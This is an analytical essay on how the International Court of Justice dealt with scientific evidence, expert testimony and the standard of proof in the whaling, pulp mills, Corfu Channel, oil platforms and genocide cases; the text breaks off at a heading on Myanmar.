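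The Court said that it was in no position to judge whether one value had scientific advantages over another, and it did not say that Japan should have chosen twelve years or a faster decline. Instead it looked for Japan's reasons. Six measurements determined the minke target, and the plan gave some explanation for only one of them, the age at which the whales reach sexual maturity. Yet the unexplained choices consistently led to a figure of about 850. Mangel had testified that a smaller catch could give nearly the same accuracy, and Japan did not refute this.

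Japan also changed its explanation for the six-year period. In its written pleadings it cited the need for at least three data points from each research area. At the hearings it suggested that the period matched the programme's six-yearly review, then withdrew that explanation and said the period matched the review of the Commission's procedure for setting catch limits.

Japan's targets for fin whales and humpbacks were inconsistent with its own calculations. Japan had doubled the minke target from about 400 a year under JARPA, mainly on the ground that it now aimed to model how whale species compete for krill, the small crustaceans they eat. This aim also required data on the two larger species. Japan's researchers had calculated that they needed at least 131 whales of each of those species a year to detect a particular change in the age of maturity, but they set the targets at 50 and used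 a twelve-year period for both. As a result, Japan would have had no statistically useful data on two of the three species in its model at the six-year review.

Another problem with the fin whale target, Walløe pointed out, was that the crews could not collect a random sample. Most of the population lives north of the research area, and the ships could take only smaller animals.

The Court also counted the timing of JARPA II against Japan. Japan started the programme a year before the Scientific Committee's final review of JARPA, explaining that waiting would have left a gap of one or two years in its data. But it did not explain why it could not have avoided the gap by catching 440 minke whales a year, JARPA's maximum, during JARPA II's two-year trial phase. The crews killed 853 in the first of those years. The Court thought the weaknesses in Japan's explanation supported Australia's theory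 that Japan's priority was to continue whaling without a pause.

### How Japan carried out the plan

Japan attributed the shortfall in minke whales to a fire on its main ship in 2006–07 and to sabotage by anti-whaling activists. The judges accepted that sabotage could have reduced some catches, but the crews had taken only 505 and 551 minke whales in the two seasons before the incidents Japan described. Japan took no humpbacks for a political reason. It had agreed to a request from the Commission's chair not to hunt them, though its permits still authorised 50 a year.

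Japan argued that the smaller catches had not ruined the research, because it could run the research for longer or accept less precise results. This weakened its case for the original target of 850 whales a year, since it implied that useful research was possible with fewer. Japan also said that it could study fin whales and humpbacks for its model without killing them, which suggested that killing them was not strictly necessary for the model. It did not change its objectives or targets during these years.

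The judgment spends 68 paragraphs on the size of the catch and only nine on three remaining factors:

- **Time frame.** JARPA II had no end date. Japan said that monitoring an ecosystem is continuous work, but the Court thought that a time frame with intermediate targets would have been more appropriate.
- **Scientific output.** Japan could point to two peer-reviewed papers since 2005. They used data from seven and two minke whales, and neither related to the programme's objectives. Japan had also submitted eight papers to the Scientific Committee, six of which were reports on the voyages.
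- **Cooperation.** Gales testified that JARPA II operated in complete isolation from other Antarctic research. Walløe replied that international cooperation would be difficult for personal and political reasons, because scientists disagree so strongly about killing whales. Japan's examples of cooperation with Japanese institutes all came from the earlier JARPA.

The Court held, by twelve votes to four, that the permits did not fall within Article VIII. Japan had therefore broken the ban on commercial whaling and two other rules that applied to its fin whale catches. The Court ordered it to revoke the existing permits and grant no more under JARPA II. The Court ruled against Australia on one point, finding by thirteen votes to three that Japan had properly submitted its plan to the Scientific Committee for review.

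### Why the Court neither defined science nor judged motives

Australia had offered a definition of scientific research, based mainly on Mangel's evidence. It required clear and achievable questions, appropriate methods that involve killing whales only when nothing else will work, peer review, and no harm to whale stocks. The Court was not persuaded that the treaty required all this. The experts disagreed about how specific a research question must be. In its resolutions, the Commission asked governments to consider non-lethal methods but did not require them, and many of the resolutions had passed without Japan's support. Peer review is common among scientists, but the treaty relies on review by the Scientific Committee. Nobody claimed that the catches would harm the stocks.

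The Court concluded that Australia's list described one expert's view of good research rather than the meaning of the treaty's words. It did not write its own definition because it could decide the case without one.

Gogarty and Lawrence (2017), in *The ICJ Whaling Case*, argued that the Court defined science while denying that it was doing so. The judges relied on JARPA II's stated objectives, systematic data collection, scientific staff and fit with the Commission's guidelines to conclude that it was research. Gogarty and Lawrence pointed out that these are also criteria for science, and that the Court did not explain why it preferred them to peer review, novelty or rigour.

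Mangel's account suggests a reply, even though the Court rejected his definition. Because the treaty requires both "scientific research" and killing "for purposes of" it, the judges could accept the label "scientific research" provisionally and consider scientific practice when they reviewed the design. Gogarty and Lawrence are right that even a loose standard is a standard, but this one did little harm, because JARPA II met it and Japan still lost. A general definition could also have had effects well beyond whaling, since, according to Mangel, about 40 international environmental agreements mention scientific research without defining it.

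Gogarty and Lawrence also complained that nobody can apply the Court's test until a programme has run for several years and killed many whales. A court does have to wait to judge a programme's scientific output and to compare its catches with its targets. But several of the worst faults were already visible in the 2005 plan, which set a target of 50 whales where the researchers had calculated 131, used conflicting research periods, and included no study of alternatives.

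Australia also wanted the judges to consider why Japan was whaling. It quoted a Japanese official who said in 1983 that the government wanted whaling to "continue in some form or another". In 2012 the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency told a parliamentary subcommittee that the programme was necessary for a stable supply of minke meat, which was prized as sashimi.

The Court held that the intentions of individual officials do not determine whether a programme is scientific research. Governments often pursue several goals with one policy, so a programme may be genuine research even if some officials support it for other reasons. But the research objectives alone must justify the number of whales killed, and a government may not kill more to raise money for the research.

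This approach meant that the judges did not have to find that Japan had acted in bad faith. Gogarty and Lawrence thought that the diplomatic consequences of such a finding had influenced the Court. The Court still considered motive indirectly. It used the remark about sashimi to reject Japan's argument that its choice of species distinguished its programme from commercial whaling. It also said the evidence suggested that funding had played a role in the programme's design.

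### The dissents

The four judges who voted against the finding of breach were Hisashi Owada of Japan, Ronny Abraham of France, Mohamed Bennouna of Morocco and Abdulqawi Yusuf of Somalia. They mainly objected that the Court had taken on work that belonged to scientists or to the Japanese government.

Owada argued that the treaty leaves the design of research mainly to the government that grants the permit, according to the International Court of Justice's summary of *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). He would have presumed that Japan acted in good faith unless Australia conclusively proved otherwise. He also said that defects in a research programme do not turn it into commercial whaling. This is a serious objection, because honest scientists also design bad studies. The best answer is that the defects in Japan's programme formed a pattern. Its unexplained choices produced a large target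 for the species whose meat was in demand, while the targets for the species that supposedly justified that large target were too small to be useful.

Abraham thought that the words "for purposes of" necessarily refer to a government's aims, so the Court had to ask what Japan was trying to do. In his view the judges had instead acted like a scientific committee, and had found only doubts, which did not justify ruling against Japan. He would have ruled against Japan only if the mismatch between aims and methods had been manifest, or the sample sizes manifestly excessive.

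Whether doubts are enough depends on which side had the burden of proof. Owada objected that the majority had in effect put that burden on Japan. The majority's approach has a practical justification, since Japan was the party that knew why its scientists had made their choices.

Bennouna argued that the Court could not find a breach of the rules on commercial whaling without showing that JARPA II was commercial. He thought it was not commercial, because it was not run for profit. The majority replied that the rules cover all whaling except scientific whaling and aboriginal subsistence whaling, because otherwise some whaling would fall outside the treaty.

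Bennouna would also have left the evaluation to the Commission and its Scientific Committee. But the committee would probably have left the question unanswered, because it cannot make binding findings about permits and generally adopts no majority view when its members disagree. In 2005, 63 of its participants declined to join the review of JARPA II because the committee had not yet finished reviewing JARPA.

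Yusuf criticised the distinction between a programme that involves research and one that is for purposes of research. As Gogarty and Lawrence quote him, he compared the majority to someone who can identify activities undertaken for the purpose of X but cannot define X. This criticism is weaker than it sounds, because even without a general definition of sterilisation, a judge can conclude that a clinic with one steriliser did not need 400 tonnes of gas. The judge would need a definition only if the parties disagreed about whether some use of the gas counted as sterilisation.

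### The World Trade Organization's approach

Owada also objected that the majority had borrowed its test from trade law and misapplied it. A World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement allows members to restrict food imports on health grounds, but only if they base the restrictions on scientific principles and a risk assessment.

The leading cases arose from a European ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, which the United States and Canada challenged. In *Hormones* (1998), the WTO's Appellate Body held that a panel should assess the facts objectively, without deciding them afresh or deferring completely to the government. Building on this in *Continued Suspension* (2008), a later stage of the same dispute, it said that the government assesses the risk and the panel reviews that assessment. The panel should decide only whether the assessment rests on "coherent reasoning and respectable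 scientific evidence", not whether it is correct.

As Gogarty and Lawrence describe the method, a panel identifies the science the government relied on and checks that it came from a qualified and respected source. The work must be rigorous enough to count as legitimate science by the standards of the field, but it may be a minority view. The panel then examines whether the government reasoned objectively and coherently from that science. The Appellate Body confirmed this approach in *Apples*, a 2010 case about Australian restrictions on apples from New Zealand.

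Japan itself had quoted the sentence about coherent reasoning when it changed its position late in the whaling hearings. Owada accepted the standard but argued that the majority had used it for the opposite of its purpose by making its own assessment of the programme. He would have asked only whether Japan's plan was coherent and had support among respectable whale specialists, even if most specialists disagreed with it. Gogarty and Lawrence were concerned that the Court had not explained why a test developed for the trade agreement should suit the whaling treaty, which lacks the agreement's explicit requirements about science.

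Borrowing the WTO's test probably did not change the result. Kenneth Keith, a New Zealand judge who voted with the majority, asked whether Japan's decision was supported by "coherent scientific reasoning", which is close to the WTO's wording. He stressed that the programme had to be justifiable, a lower standard than justified. He still ruled against Japan because he found no such reasoning behind its decisions on lethal methods and sample sizes. A minority scientific view could have helped Japan under the WTO's approach, but Japan's main difficulty was that it had recorded so few reasons of any kind.

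A WTO panel checks the quality of the science behind a measure, while a court applying the whaling test mainly compares a programme with the objectives the government has chosen for it. A programme based on poor science could therefore pass the whaling test if its parts were consistent with one another.

### What a better-documented pretext would survive

The test works well against a government whose numbers do not follow from its own aims. Judges without training in marine biology can see that 50 falls short of 131, and that a target makes little sense if the government misses it year after year and never revises the plan. Much of the evidence against Japan came from its own plan, its catch records and the expert it had called.

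A government that had studied the judgment could avoid many of these mistakes. Gogarty and Lawrence imagined a government announcing a study of how eating whale meat affects public health. The study would require killing whales, and the Court does not judge whether an objective is worthwhile. The Commission's guidelines might not exclude the study either, since they accept research on hypotheses unrelated to managing marine life.

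The size of the catch would still have to match the study. If 1,000 people each ate 200 grams of whale meat a week for a year, they would consume about 10 tonnes. Even if only a third of a minke whale were edible, four whales would be enough. To justify killing 300 a year, the government would need to enrol about 75,000 people.

A better pretext would keep JARPA II's subject and give proper reasons for its numbers. The government could say it needed to detect a 1% decline in the pregnancy rate within six years, because a later warning might not leave enough time to protect the whales. Its scientists could correctly calculate that this required 1,617 whales a year, nearly twice Japan's target. The Court has said it cannot judge whether one rate or research period is scientifically better than another. If the government also documented why non-lethal methods would not work and used the same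 period for every species, the judges would have little basis for rejecting the plan.

The government would then have to carry out the plan, publish results and make changes if the catches fell short. A pretext is harder to maintain under these requirements because the government has to do some real research, but they set no numerical limit on the catch. Japan's next programme, which had a target of 333 minke whales a year and left out the two larger species, avoided several of JARPA II's inconsistencies. Drafters who want a firmer limit on a research exception, whether for whaling or for AI training, would have to put it in the treaty, for example as a maximum quantity or a requirement that an independent body approve each project in advance.

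## Whose expertise the court relies on when the parties' scientists disagree

In the whaling case the judges rarely had to choose between rival scientists, because Japan's own expert conceded so much. More often, each side's specialists stand by their government's position, and the judges must decide whom to believe about, say, the chemistry of a river. They can draw on expertise in five ways:

| Source of expertise | Who chooses the specialist | How a party can answer |
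|---|---|---|
| Expert pleading as counsel | One party | In its own speeches, but it cannot put questions |
| Party-appointed expert | One party | By cross-examination |
| Court-appointed expert | The Court, after hearing both parties | By commenting on the expert's report |
| Assessor | The Court | It cannot, because assessors advise the judges in private |
| Unnamed expert | The Court | It cannot, and may not know that the expert exists |

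Some experts plead as counsel, which means they belong to a state's delegation and explain the science much as the lawyers explain the law. The ICJ's Statute allows it to appoint non-voting assessors, but it has never done so. The Court also temporarily hires specialists, called unnamed experts, to help it understand a case, and doesn't tell the parties.

A good method for resolving scientific disagreements should get the science right, let both states answer whatever may count against them, and leave the decision to the judges. These demands can conflict. A skilled hydrologist who privately told the judges what to conclude about a river might well be right, but neither state could correct a mistake, and the hydrologist would in effect be deciding the case.

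The ICJ changed how it handled experts after *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*, a case between Argentina and Uruguay in which several judges publicly criticised the Court's methods.

### A mill on a shared river

The River Uruguay forms part of the border between the two countries. Under a 1975 treaty, a state planning works that might harm the river must inform a joint commission. Unless the commission clears the project, the state must send its plans to the other state, which has 180 days to object. If it objects, the two states have another 180 days to negotiate. The treaty also requires both states to prevent pollution and lets either take a dispute to the ICJ.

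Uruguay authorised two mills at Fray Bentos, on its bank of the river, to make paper pulp from eucalyptus wood. A Spanish company planned the first but never built it. A Finnish company, Botnia, opened the second in November 2007. Argentina had sued Uruguay in 2006, and it eventually asked the Court to have the mill dismantled.

In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (International Court of Justice, 2010), the judges could decide whether Uruguay had followed the procedure without any chemistry, by comparing the dates on its permits with the dates on which it had informed the commission and Argentina. They held by thirteen votes to one that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform, notify and negotiate. The one vote against came from the judge Uruguay had chosen for the case, as a party may do if the Court has no judge of its nationality. In *Separate Opinion of Judge Greenwood*,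 Greenwood (2010) agreed that Uruguay had informed Argentina too late, but did not think that clearing a site or laying foundations showed bad faith in the negotiations.

Pollution was a much harder question. Scientists from two Argentine universities had written a report of more than 400 pages on the mill's first 18 months. Uruguay's environmental agency had been testing the water since March 2006. The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's lender to private companies, had helped finance the mill and hired its own consultants to check on it. Between them, Argentina, Uruguay's agency and Botnia took water samples at 30 sites. Some of the scientists then addressed the Court as counsel, so neither the other side nor the judges could question them as experts.

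Argentina and Uruguay also disagreed about whose reports to trust. Uruguay wanted the judges to be cautious about experts hired for the case and to give "special weight" to the lender's consultants. Argentina said the judges should consider the quality of each report as well as its author's independence. The Court declined to rank the experts and said it would mainly weigh the measurements rather than the parties' conflicting interpretations of them.

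### Reading the measurements

This approach worked well for dissolved oxygen, which fish need. Argentina said late in the case that the average had fallen to 3.8 milligrams per litre, below the commission's minimum of 5.6. Uruguay replied that Argentina had misread a Spanish word in a table. The figures were for *oxidabilidad*, the water's demand for oxygen, which should be low. The Court checked this against other measurements. Uruguay's agency had measured an average of 9.4, and Argentina's own report described the oxygen levels as normal.

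Phosphorus is a nutrient that makes algae multiply, and both sides agreed that the river contained a lot of it. Uruguay estimated that about 19,000 tonnes entered the river each year, including about 15 tonnes (less than 0.1%) from the mill, and Argentina did not dispute these figures. Neither Argentina nor the commission had set a limit for phosphorus, so the judges applied Uruguay's. The mill's waste water averaged 0.59 milligrams per litre in 2008, well below the discharge limit of 5. The river exceeded the separate water-quality limit of 0.025, but its phosphorus level was already high before the mill opened. Botnia had also made an agreement on treating the town's sewage to offset what the mill added. The Court concluded that the mill's share was insignificant.

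The yearly total is less helpful in explaining an algal bloom that appeared on 4 February 2009. Both governments accepted that blooms depend on heat and on slow or reversed flow as well as on nutrients, so the relevant figure was the concentration in one stretch of water over a few hot days. Argentina blamed the mill, citing substances from it in the algae and satellite images of chlorophyll. Uruguay suggested that the bloom had started far upstream, or that sewage from carnival crowds in a nearby Argentine town had fed it. The Court held that Argentina had not proved its explanation, but did not say which explanation was right.

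Two other claims concerned toxic substances:

- **Nonylphenols.** These are chemicals from certain detergents. Argentina's scientists took 46 measurements and found the highest concentrations near the mill and in the bloom, and they reported a rapid rise in the riverbed sediment. Uruguay produced sworn statements from Botnia officials that the mill had never used detergents containing them. The Court found no clear evidence of a link.
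- **Dioxins.** Argentina relied on a rising trend in the sediment and on a single fish with elevated levels. Uruguay answered that the species migrates widely, that many other factories stand along the river, and that the mill's waste water contained no more dioxin than the river had before. The Court again found no clear evidence.

The court held by eleven votes to three that Uruguay had not broken its duties to protect the river. The mill could stay, and Argentina's only remedy was the declaration that Uruguay had ignored the procedure.

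### The judges who wanted experts

Awn Al-Khasawneh of Jordan and Bruno Simma of Germany voted against the finding on pollution, although they did not think Argentina had proved its case. In *Joint Dissenting Opinion of Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma*, they said that neither they nor their colleagues were in a position to tell which side was right. They thought no ordinary court could determine unaided how phosphorus binds to sediment, or whether a two-dimensional or a three-dimensional model better describes the river's flow. The majority had listened to the parties, asked "a few token questions" and ruled that Argentina had not met its burden of proof. The dissenters considered it unfair for a court to hold that a party has failed to prove something if the judges do not understand the evidence.

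They thought that the Court should have asked the parties to present their scientists as experts who could be questioned, or should have appointed its own experts. Other tribunals already appointed experts. World Trade Organization panels usually chose three to six, who first gave their views in writing and then discussed them at a meeting with both sides. In a 2007 arbitration between Guyana and Suriname, the tribunal gave a hydrographer specific questions and let both states comment on the answers before it adopted the report.

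Yusuf voted with the majority but agreed, in *Declaration of Judge Yusuf* (2010), that the Court should have sought help. He pointed out that much of the data was hard to compare because the two sides had measured the river's flow at different stations and depths and on different dates, and had sampled the water with different techniques.

Yusuf also answered the worry that experts would take over the judges' work. An expert would explain the facts and say whether the methods behind them were sound, but the judges would decide what the facts proved. The Court could also limit the experts to questions it had chosen. He quoted an arbitral tribunal's remark that a judge who asks an expert to analyse a product's chemical composition has plainly not delegated the judgment.

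### The case for the majority's method

Kenneth Keith of New Zealand gave the fullest defence in *Separate Opinion of Judge Keith* (2010). He wrote that neither government had challenged the details of the many thousands of measurements before the Court. The results were broadly consistent before and after the mill opened, upstream and downstream, and between Argentina's monitoring and Uruguay's. Another inquiry could have added little to them, and a new expert, which neither party had requested, would have gone over the same questions of interpretation that the parties' experts were already arguing about.

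Keith also relied on what Argentina's scientists had conceded. They described the changes they had detected as an "early warning" of possible future damage, which is a weaker claim than that the mill had already harmed the river. They wrote that sodium levels posed no risk, and Argentina's counsel acknowledged that dioxin levels were below environmental guidelines. These statements are persuasive because they came from Argentina, which had to prove pollution.

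Keith seems right about oxygen and the total phosphorus load. The numbers were clear, and it is hard to see how an independent expert could have changed the result. His argument is weaker on the other claims. He answered criticism of the flow data by saying the judges did not need to settle how the river flowed, but reversed flow was one of the agreed conditions for a bloom. He also noted that Uruguay's agency monitored every disputed substance except nonylphenols. For nonylphenols, the judges had to weigh Argentina's measurements against the company's denials. A chemist working for the Court could have tested the waste water and sediment and inspected the mill's cleaning products.

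Even a good expert could not have answered every question. The bloom had vanished soon after it appeared, about seven months before the hearings, so nobody could take new samples.

### Experts whom the parties never meet

Al-Khasawneh and Simma also objected to the Court consulting experts without telling the parties. French-speaking lawyers call these people *experts fantômes*, or ghost experts. The judges quoted Robert Jennings, a former president of the Court, who had written that it fairly often employed mapmakers, hydrographers, geographers and linguists in this way. The Court's registrar, Philippe Couvreur, had described such people as temporary staff who gave scientific opinions in confidence. The dissenters thought this might be excusable for minor matters but not where the case depended on the science.

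Yusuf defended the practice in *Le recours à des experts désignés par la Cour* (Yusuf, 2018), a speech he gave to the UN General Assembly's legal committee in October 2018, when he was president of the Court. He said that the experts involved were temporary officials of the Registry, the Court's administrative staff. According to him, they wrote no reports, so the parties had nothing to comment on. They helped to put the Court's decisions into concrete form, he said, and gave information to individual judges who asked for it.

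This is a good answer if the specialist is drawing a boundary line the judges have already chosen, but a poor one if a judge asks whether a river model is reliable. Advice given in conversation can influence a judgment as much as a written report, and the parties have even less chance to discover that it was wrong. Yusuf's description is also hard to reconcile with Couvreur's, which included scientific opinions.

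### Cross-examination after 2010

The majority in *Pulp Mills* accepted one of the criticisms, stating that people who give evidence from scientific knowledge should testify as experts or witnesses so that the other party and the judges can question them. According to Yusuf's speech, the Court then began writing to parties before hearings to ask them to call the experts whose reports they relied on. Experts no longer plead as counsel, a change already apparent in the whaling case.

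The Court went further in two cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua that it heard together in 2015. In one, Nicaragua said that a road Costa Rica had built beside the San Juan River was filling the river with sediment. Devaney (2021), in *Reappraising the Role of Experts in Recent Cases*, describes how the judges asked in advance to hear two experts by name, one from each side. A party cannot summon the other side's expert, so without the Court's request a state could have relied on a written report and not called its author to testify. The experts also gave their evidence in chief as a written summary so that the hearing could begin with cross-examination.

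The Court used both sides' estimates to conclude that the road contributed at most 2% of the river's sediment. As in *Pulp Mills*, the applicant failed to prove significant harm but won on procedure, because Costa Rica had not assessed the road's environmental impact before building it. Unlike in *Pulp Mills*, the judges had been able to question the experts who made the estimates.

Cross-examination is good at exposing gaps, inconsistencies and personal interests. Questioning in the whaling case, for instance, revealed that Japan's expert had received a high Japanese honour and had worked for years with Japanese whale scientists. Cross-examination is less useful when two competent specialists disagree about which model is better, because an expert may give a wrong answer confidently or explain a right one poorly.

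The parties also choose and pay these experts, and lawyers often help them write their reports. Experts must promise to be sincere, but Devaney points out that neither the Court's Statute nor its Rules require them to be independent. He proposes that anyone who helped prepare a state's case should not testify for it, so the state would have to hire a different expert to testify. This would make testimony more credible, but it would be expensive for poorer countries and perhaps impossible in a field with few specialists.

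Sometimes the experts narrow a dispute so far that the judges have little left to decide. Bolivia had long maintained that the Silala, a small river that rises in its territory, flowed into Chile only because a railway company had dug channels in the 1920s. Chile sued in 2016 to establish that the Silala was an international watercourse, which the two countries must share equitably. Bolivia's own consultants concluded that much of the water would cross the border even without the channels, and Bolivia gradually gave up its position.

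Two experts for Chile and three for Bolivia answered questions in April 2022. One of Chile's experts, the hydrologist Howard Wheater, had been in Argentina's delegation in *Pulp Mills*. The two teams still disagreed about how much the channels had increased the flow, but the judges did not need to choose between their figures because the governments now agreed on the main legal points. In December 2022 the Court held that most of the claims no longer required a decision. The disagreement had narrowed largely through years of field studies and written exchanges, before lawyers cross-examined the experts.

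### Experts appointed by the Court

The Court can also choose specialists itself. In his 2018 speech, Yusuf gave two reasons why it might need to. Experts who plead as counsel are not questioned, although the practice of using them as counsel had mostly stopped by then. And a state is unlikely to call an expert who might damage its case, so the judges may hear only opinions that suit one side or the other. He thought appointing experts was especially useful when the judges have to resolve a scientific disagreement between the parties to decide the case. It may also help when one state refuses to take part.

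But Yusuf warned that appointing experts can upset the balance between the parties. Suppose that in the gas example B has no good evidence of how much gas the factories used. If the Court's own engineers establish that it was 350 tonnes, the Court has in effect made B's case for it. A would complain that B should have lost. B would reply that only A could give access to the factories, and that the Court should care more about the truth than about who found it. The Court can reduce the problem by appointing experts to assess evidence that a party has already produced, though that would not help B if it had none.

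The ICJ has rarely appointed its own experts. In the 1940s it appointed naval experts in *Corfu Channel*, a case about mines off the Albanian coast, and then others to value the damage. In 1984 Canada and the United States jointly nominated an expert to help plot their maritime boundary. The Court did not appoint experts on its own initiative again until 2016, 67 years after its second appointment in *Corfu Channel*.

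The 2016 appointment concerned another dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, about where their maritime boundary began. The starting point depended on where the land boundary met the Caribbean, on a stretch of coast that the river and the sea keep reshaping. An earlier judgment had left it unclear whether a channel still separated a coastal wetland from the beach. The Court asked two independent experts to report on the state of the coast between the two countries' proposed starting points. They visited the area and found that the channel no longer existed. Relying on their findings, the judges held that Costa Rica's territory extended along the coast as far as the river mouth.

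An appointed expert is well suited to a narrow, physical question like this one, which two people could answer by visiting the site. Both governments could comment on the report, and the judges still had to interpret the 1858 treaty that defined the border. According to Devaney, neither side called experts of its own at the hearings.

The Court gave its experts a much harder task in *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (International Court of Justice, 2022). In 2005 it had held Uganda responsible for unlawful force, killings and looting in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. When the two states failed to agree on compensation, the Court appointed four experts to help it assess the loss of life, property damage and loss of natural resources. They worked some twenty years after the events, in a region where few families had death certificates or receipts.

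The Court followed its experts' figures much more closely on gold, diamonds and other looted resources than on deaths. One expert estimated that the conflict had caused several million more deaths than would otherwise have occurred, including deaths from disease and hunger. The judges could not attribute all of these to Uganda. They concluded that it owed compensation for between 10,000 and 15,000 deaths, while the Congo had claimed 180,000.

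The Congo had hoped for about $11 billion, according to TRT World's *ICJ Orders Uganda to Pay DRC $325M in War Reparations* (2022). The Panafrican News Agency reported how the Court divided the $325 million it awarded:

| Type of damage | Award |
|---|---|
| Harm to people | $225 million |
| Property | $40 million |
| Natural resources | $60 million |

The Court awarded about 3% of what the Congo claimed, but the experts' findings do not account for the whole reduction. Around half of the money claimed was for damage to the Congo's economy as a whole, which the experts did not examine. The Court rejected that part because the Congo had not shown a sufficient causal link to Uganda's conduct.

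Because records were missing, the judges awarded what *The International Court of Justice's 2022 Reparations Judgment in DRC v Uganda* calls a "global sum", without calculating a separate amount for each death or injury. This left the decision to the judges, but it also means nobody can tell from the $225 million awarded for harm to people how much weight the Court gave its own experts.

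## How much proof a court demands, and when it will infer a breach

Judges must decide how sure they need to be before they rule against a state. The ICJ's Statute and Rules set no standard of proof, probably in part because the judges come from different legal traditions. Courts in English-speaking countries generally require a civil claim to be more likely true than not, and a criminal charge to be proved beyond reasonable doubt. Judges in France and many other countries ask whether the evidence has convinced them, in both civil and criminal cases. The ICJ has adopted neither system, and its only consistent principle is that graver charges require more certain proof.

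Often nobody saw the breach, or the only witnesses work for the accused government. The applicant then has to rely on circumstantial evidence, meaning facts from which the judges can infer another fact. In 1949, in the first contentious case it decided, the Court set out how it treats such evidence.

### Mines off the Albanian coast

On 22 October 1946 the British destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine on the Albanian side of the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. A second destroyer, *Volage*, hit another mine while towing the first. The explosions killed more than forty sailors. Three weeks later British minesweepers entered the strait without Albania's permission and cut loose 22 mines, but no witness had seen anyone lay them.

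In *Corfu Channel* (1949), Britain gave three grounds for holding Albania responsible for the mine explosions. First, it suggested that Albania had laid the mines itself, but it hardly pressed the point. Second, it alleged that two Yugoslav ships had laid them with Albania's connivance. A former Yugoslav naval officer testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto those ships a few days before the explosions. The Court found his testimony inconclusive and held that "a charge of such exceptional gravity" required more certainty. Third, Britain argued that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever had laid them. Albania accepted that a government with such knowledge had a duty to warn ships.

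Britain won on this last argument. The Court held that a victim usually cannot investigate on territory another state controls, so judges should allow the victim "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The inferences must still leave no room for reasonable doubt, and they are strongest when a series of linked facts leads logically to a single conclusion. The Court also held that a state's control of its territory does not by itself prove that it knew what happened there, and does not shift the burden of proof.

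Before the explosions, Albania had been watching the strait closely. Its coastal guns had fired towards two British cruisers that May, and its government had insisted that foreign ships ask permission to pass. After the explosions, it protested about the British ships but did not investigate who had mined its waters.

The Court appointed three naval officers as experts, from Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands. They worked out that the minelayers must have passed within about 500 metres of the shore and stayed in the area for at least two hours. They then went to the Albanian coast and tested what an observer there could see and hear at night. They concluded that coastguards with binoculars, keeping a normal lookout in normal weather, must have noticed the operation.

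The Court held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five. Sergei Krylov, the Soviet judge, objected that a court cannot condemn a state on probabilities. His objection would carry more weight against the allegation that Yugoslavia had laid the mines, which the Court had rejected. The judges could find that Albania knew about the mines without deciding who had laid them or why.

Britain said it had swept the mines in November to secure them as evidence before anyone could remove them. The Court rejected this excuse and held unanimously that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty, yet it still relied on the mines as evidence. An applicant may therefore be able to use evidence it had no right to collect, although it may be held responsible for collecting it.

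The Court also asked Britain for the naval orders behind the October passage, which Albania said had been a show of force. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy, and its witnesses would not answer questions about the orders. The judges did not draw an adverse inference, which is a conclusion that the missing documents would have harmed the side that withheld them. They relied on how the ships had actually behaved, and held by fourteen votes to two that the passage was lawful.

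### Suspicion that falls short of proof

The United States faced a harder task in *Oil Platforms* (2003). Its navy had destroyed Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War. The United States said it acted in self-defence after a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker under the American flag, and a mine damaged the frigate *Samuel B. Roberts*. It therefore had to prove that Iran was responsible for both attacks.

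The American evidence about the missile included satellite pictures of alleged launch sites in Iraqi territory that Iran then occupied, statements from Kuwaiti officers, and a threat Iran's president made three months earlier. The Court found the pictures too unclear and the evidence as a whole insufficient. For the mine, the United States showed that other mines moored in the same area carried Iranian serial numbers. The Court called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", since both Iran and Iraq were laying mines during the war.

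The United States had to prove more than Britain did in 1949, though the serial numbers may look like better evidence than anything Britain had. Britain needed to show only that Albania knew of the mines, which were in waters that Albania alone controlled. The United States had to identify the attacker in a gulf where two navies were at war.

Two judges complained that the Court had called the evidence insufficient without saying what would have been enough. Thomas Buergenthal, the American judge, asked whether the evidence had to be convincing, preponderant, overwhelming or beyond reasonable doubt. Rosalyn Higgins, the British judge, wrote that states knew only that graver charges needed stronger evidence, which gave them little help in preparing a case. Their complaint is fair, because a government deciding whether to sue or collect more data first cannot tell from the judgment how far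 the American evidence fell short.

### Inferring an intention to destroy a group

The Court gave a clearer answer for genocide, the gravest charge. Genocide means committing certain acts, such as killing, with the intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part. Governments rarely write down that intent, so a court usually has to infer it from what soldiers and officials did.

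Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide during the war of 1992 to 1995. In its 2007 judgment, the Court required "fully conclusive" evidence for this charge. It would infer intent from a pattern of conduct only if the conduct could point to nothing else. It found genocide only at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 men and boys in July 1995, and did not find that those forces had acted on Serbia's behalf. It held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the genocide and to punish those who committed it. For these lesser charges, the Court required a high level of certainty "appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation", which could allow a lower standard.

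Bosnia had also asked the judges to make Serbia hand over the complete minutes of its Supreme Defence Council, which directed Serbia's army. Serbia had blacked out parts of them. The Court declined, noting that Bosnia had many other documents, especially from the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Awn Al-Khasawneh, then the Court's vice-president, argued in dissent that the majority should at least have been more willing to draw inferences against Serbia. His argument was reasonable, because the minutes might have shown how far Serbia controlled the Bosnian Serb forces, and other documents could not necessarily replace them.

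In 2015 the Court rejected genocide claims that Croatia and Serbia had brought against each other. It reworded the test so that genocidal intent must be "the only inference that could reasonably be drawn", and a far-fetched alternative would no longer defeat a claim. Serb forces had killed many Croats, but the judges thought the forces mainly wanted to drive Croats out of territory they intended to keep. In several places the forces had expelled or detained people they could have killed.

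*The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)* (Martin, 2026) points out that debates about these judgments often confuse the standard of proof with the rule of inference. The standard of proof determines how sure the judges must be that soldiers burned a village. The rule of inference determines whether the burned village, together with everything else the judges have established, shows an intention to destroy its people. In the gas example, B might prove beyond dispute that a factory bought cleaning equipment and that a tanker drove there from A's main hospital, but the judges would still have to decide whether the tanker had carried gas.

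### The evidence against Myanmar

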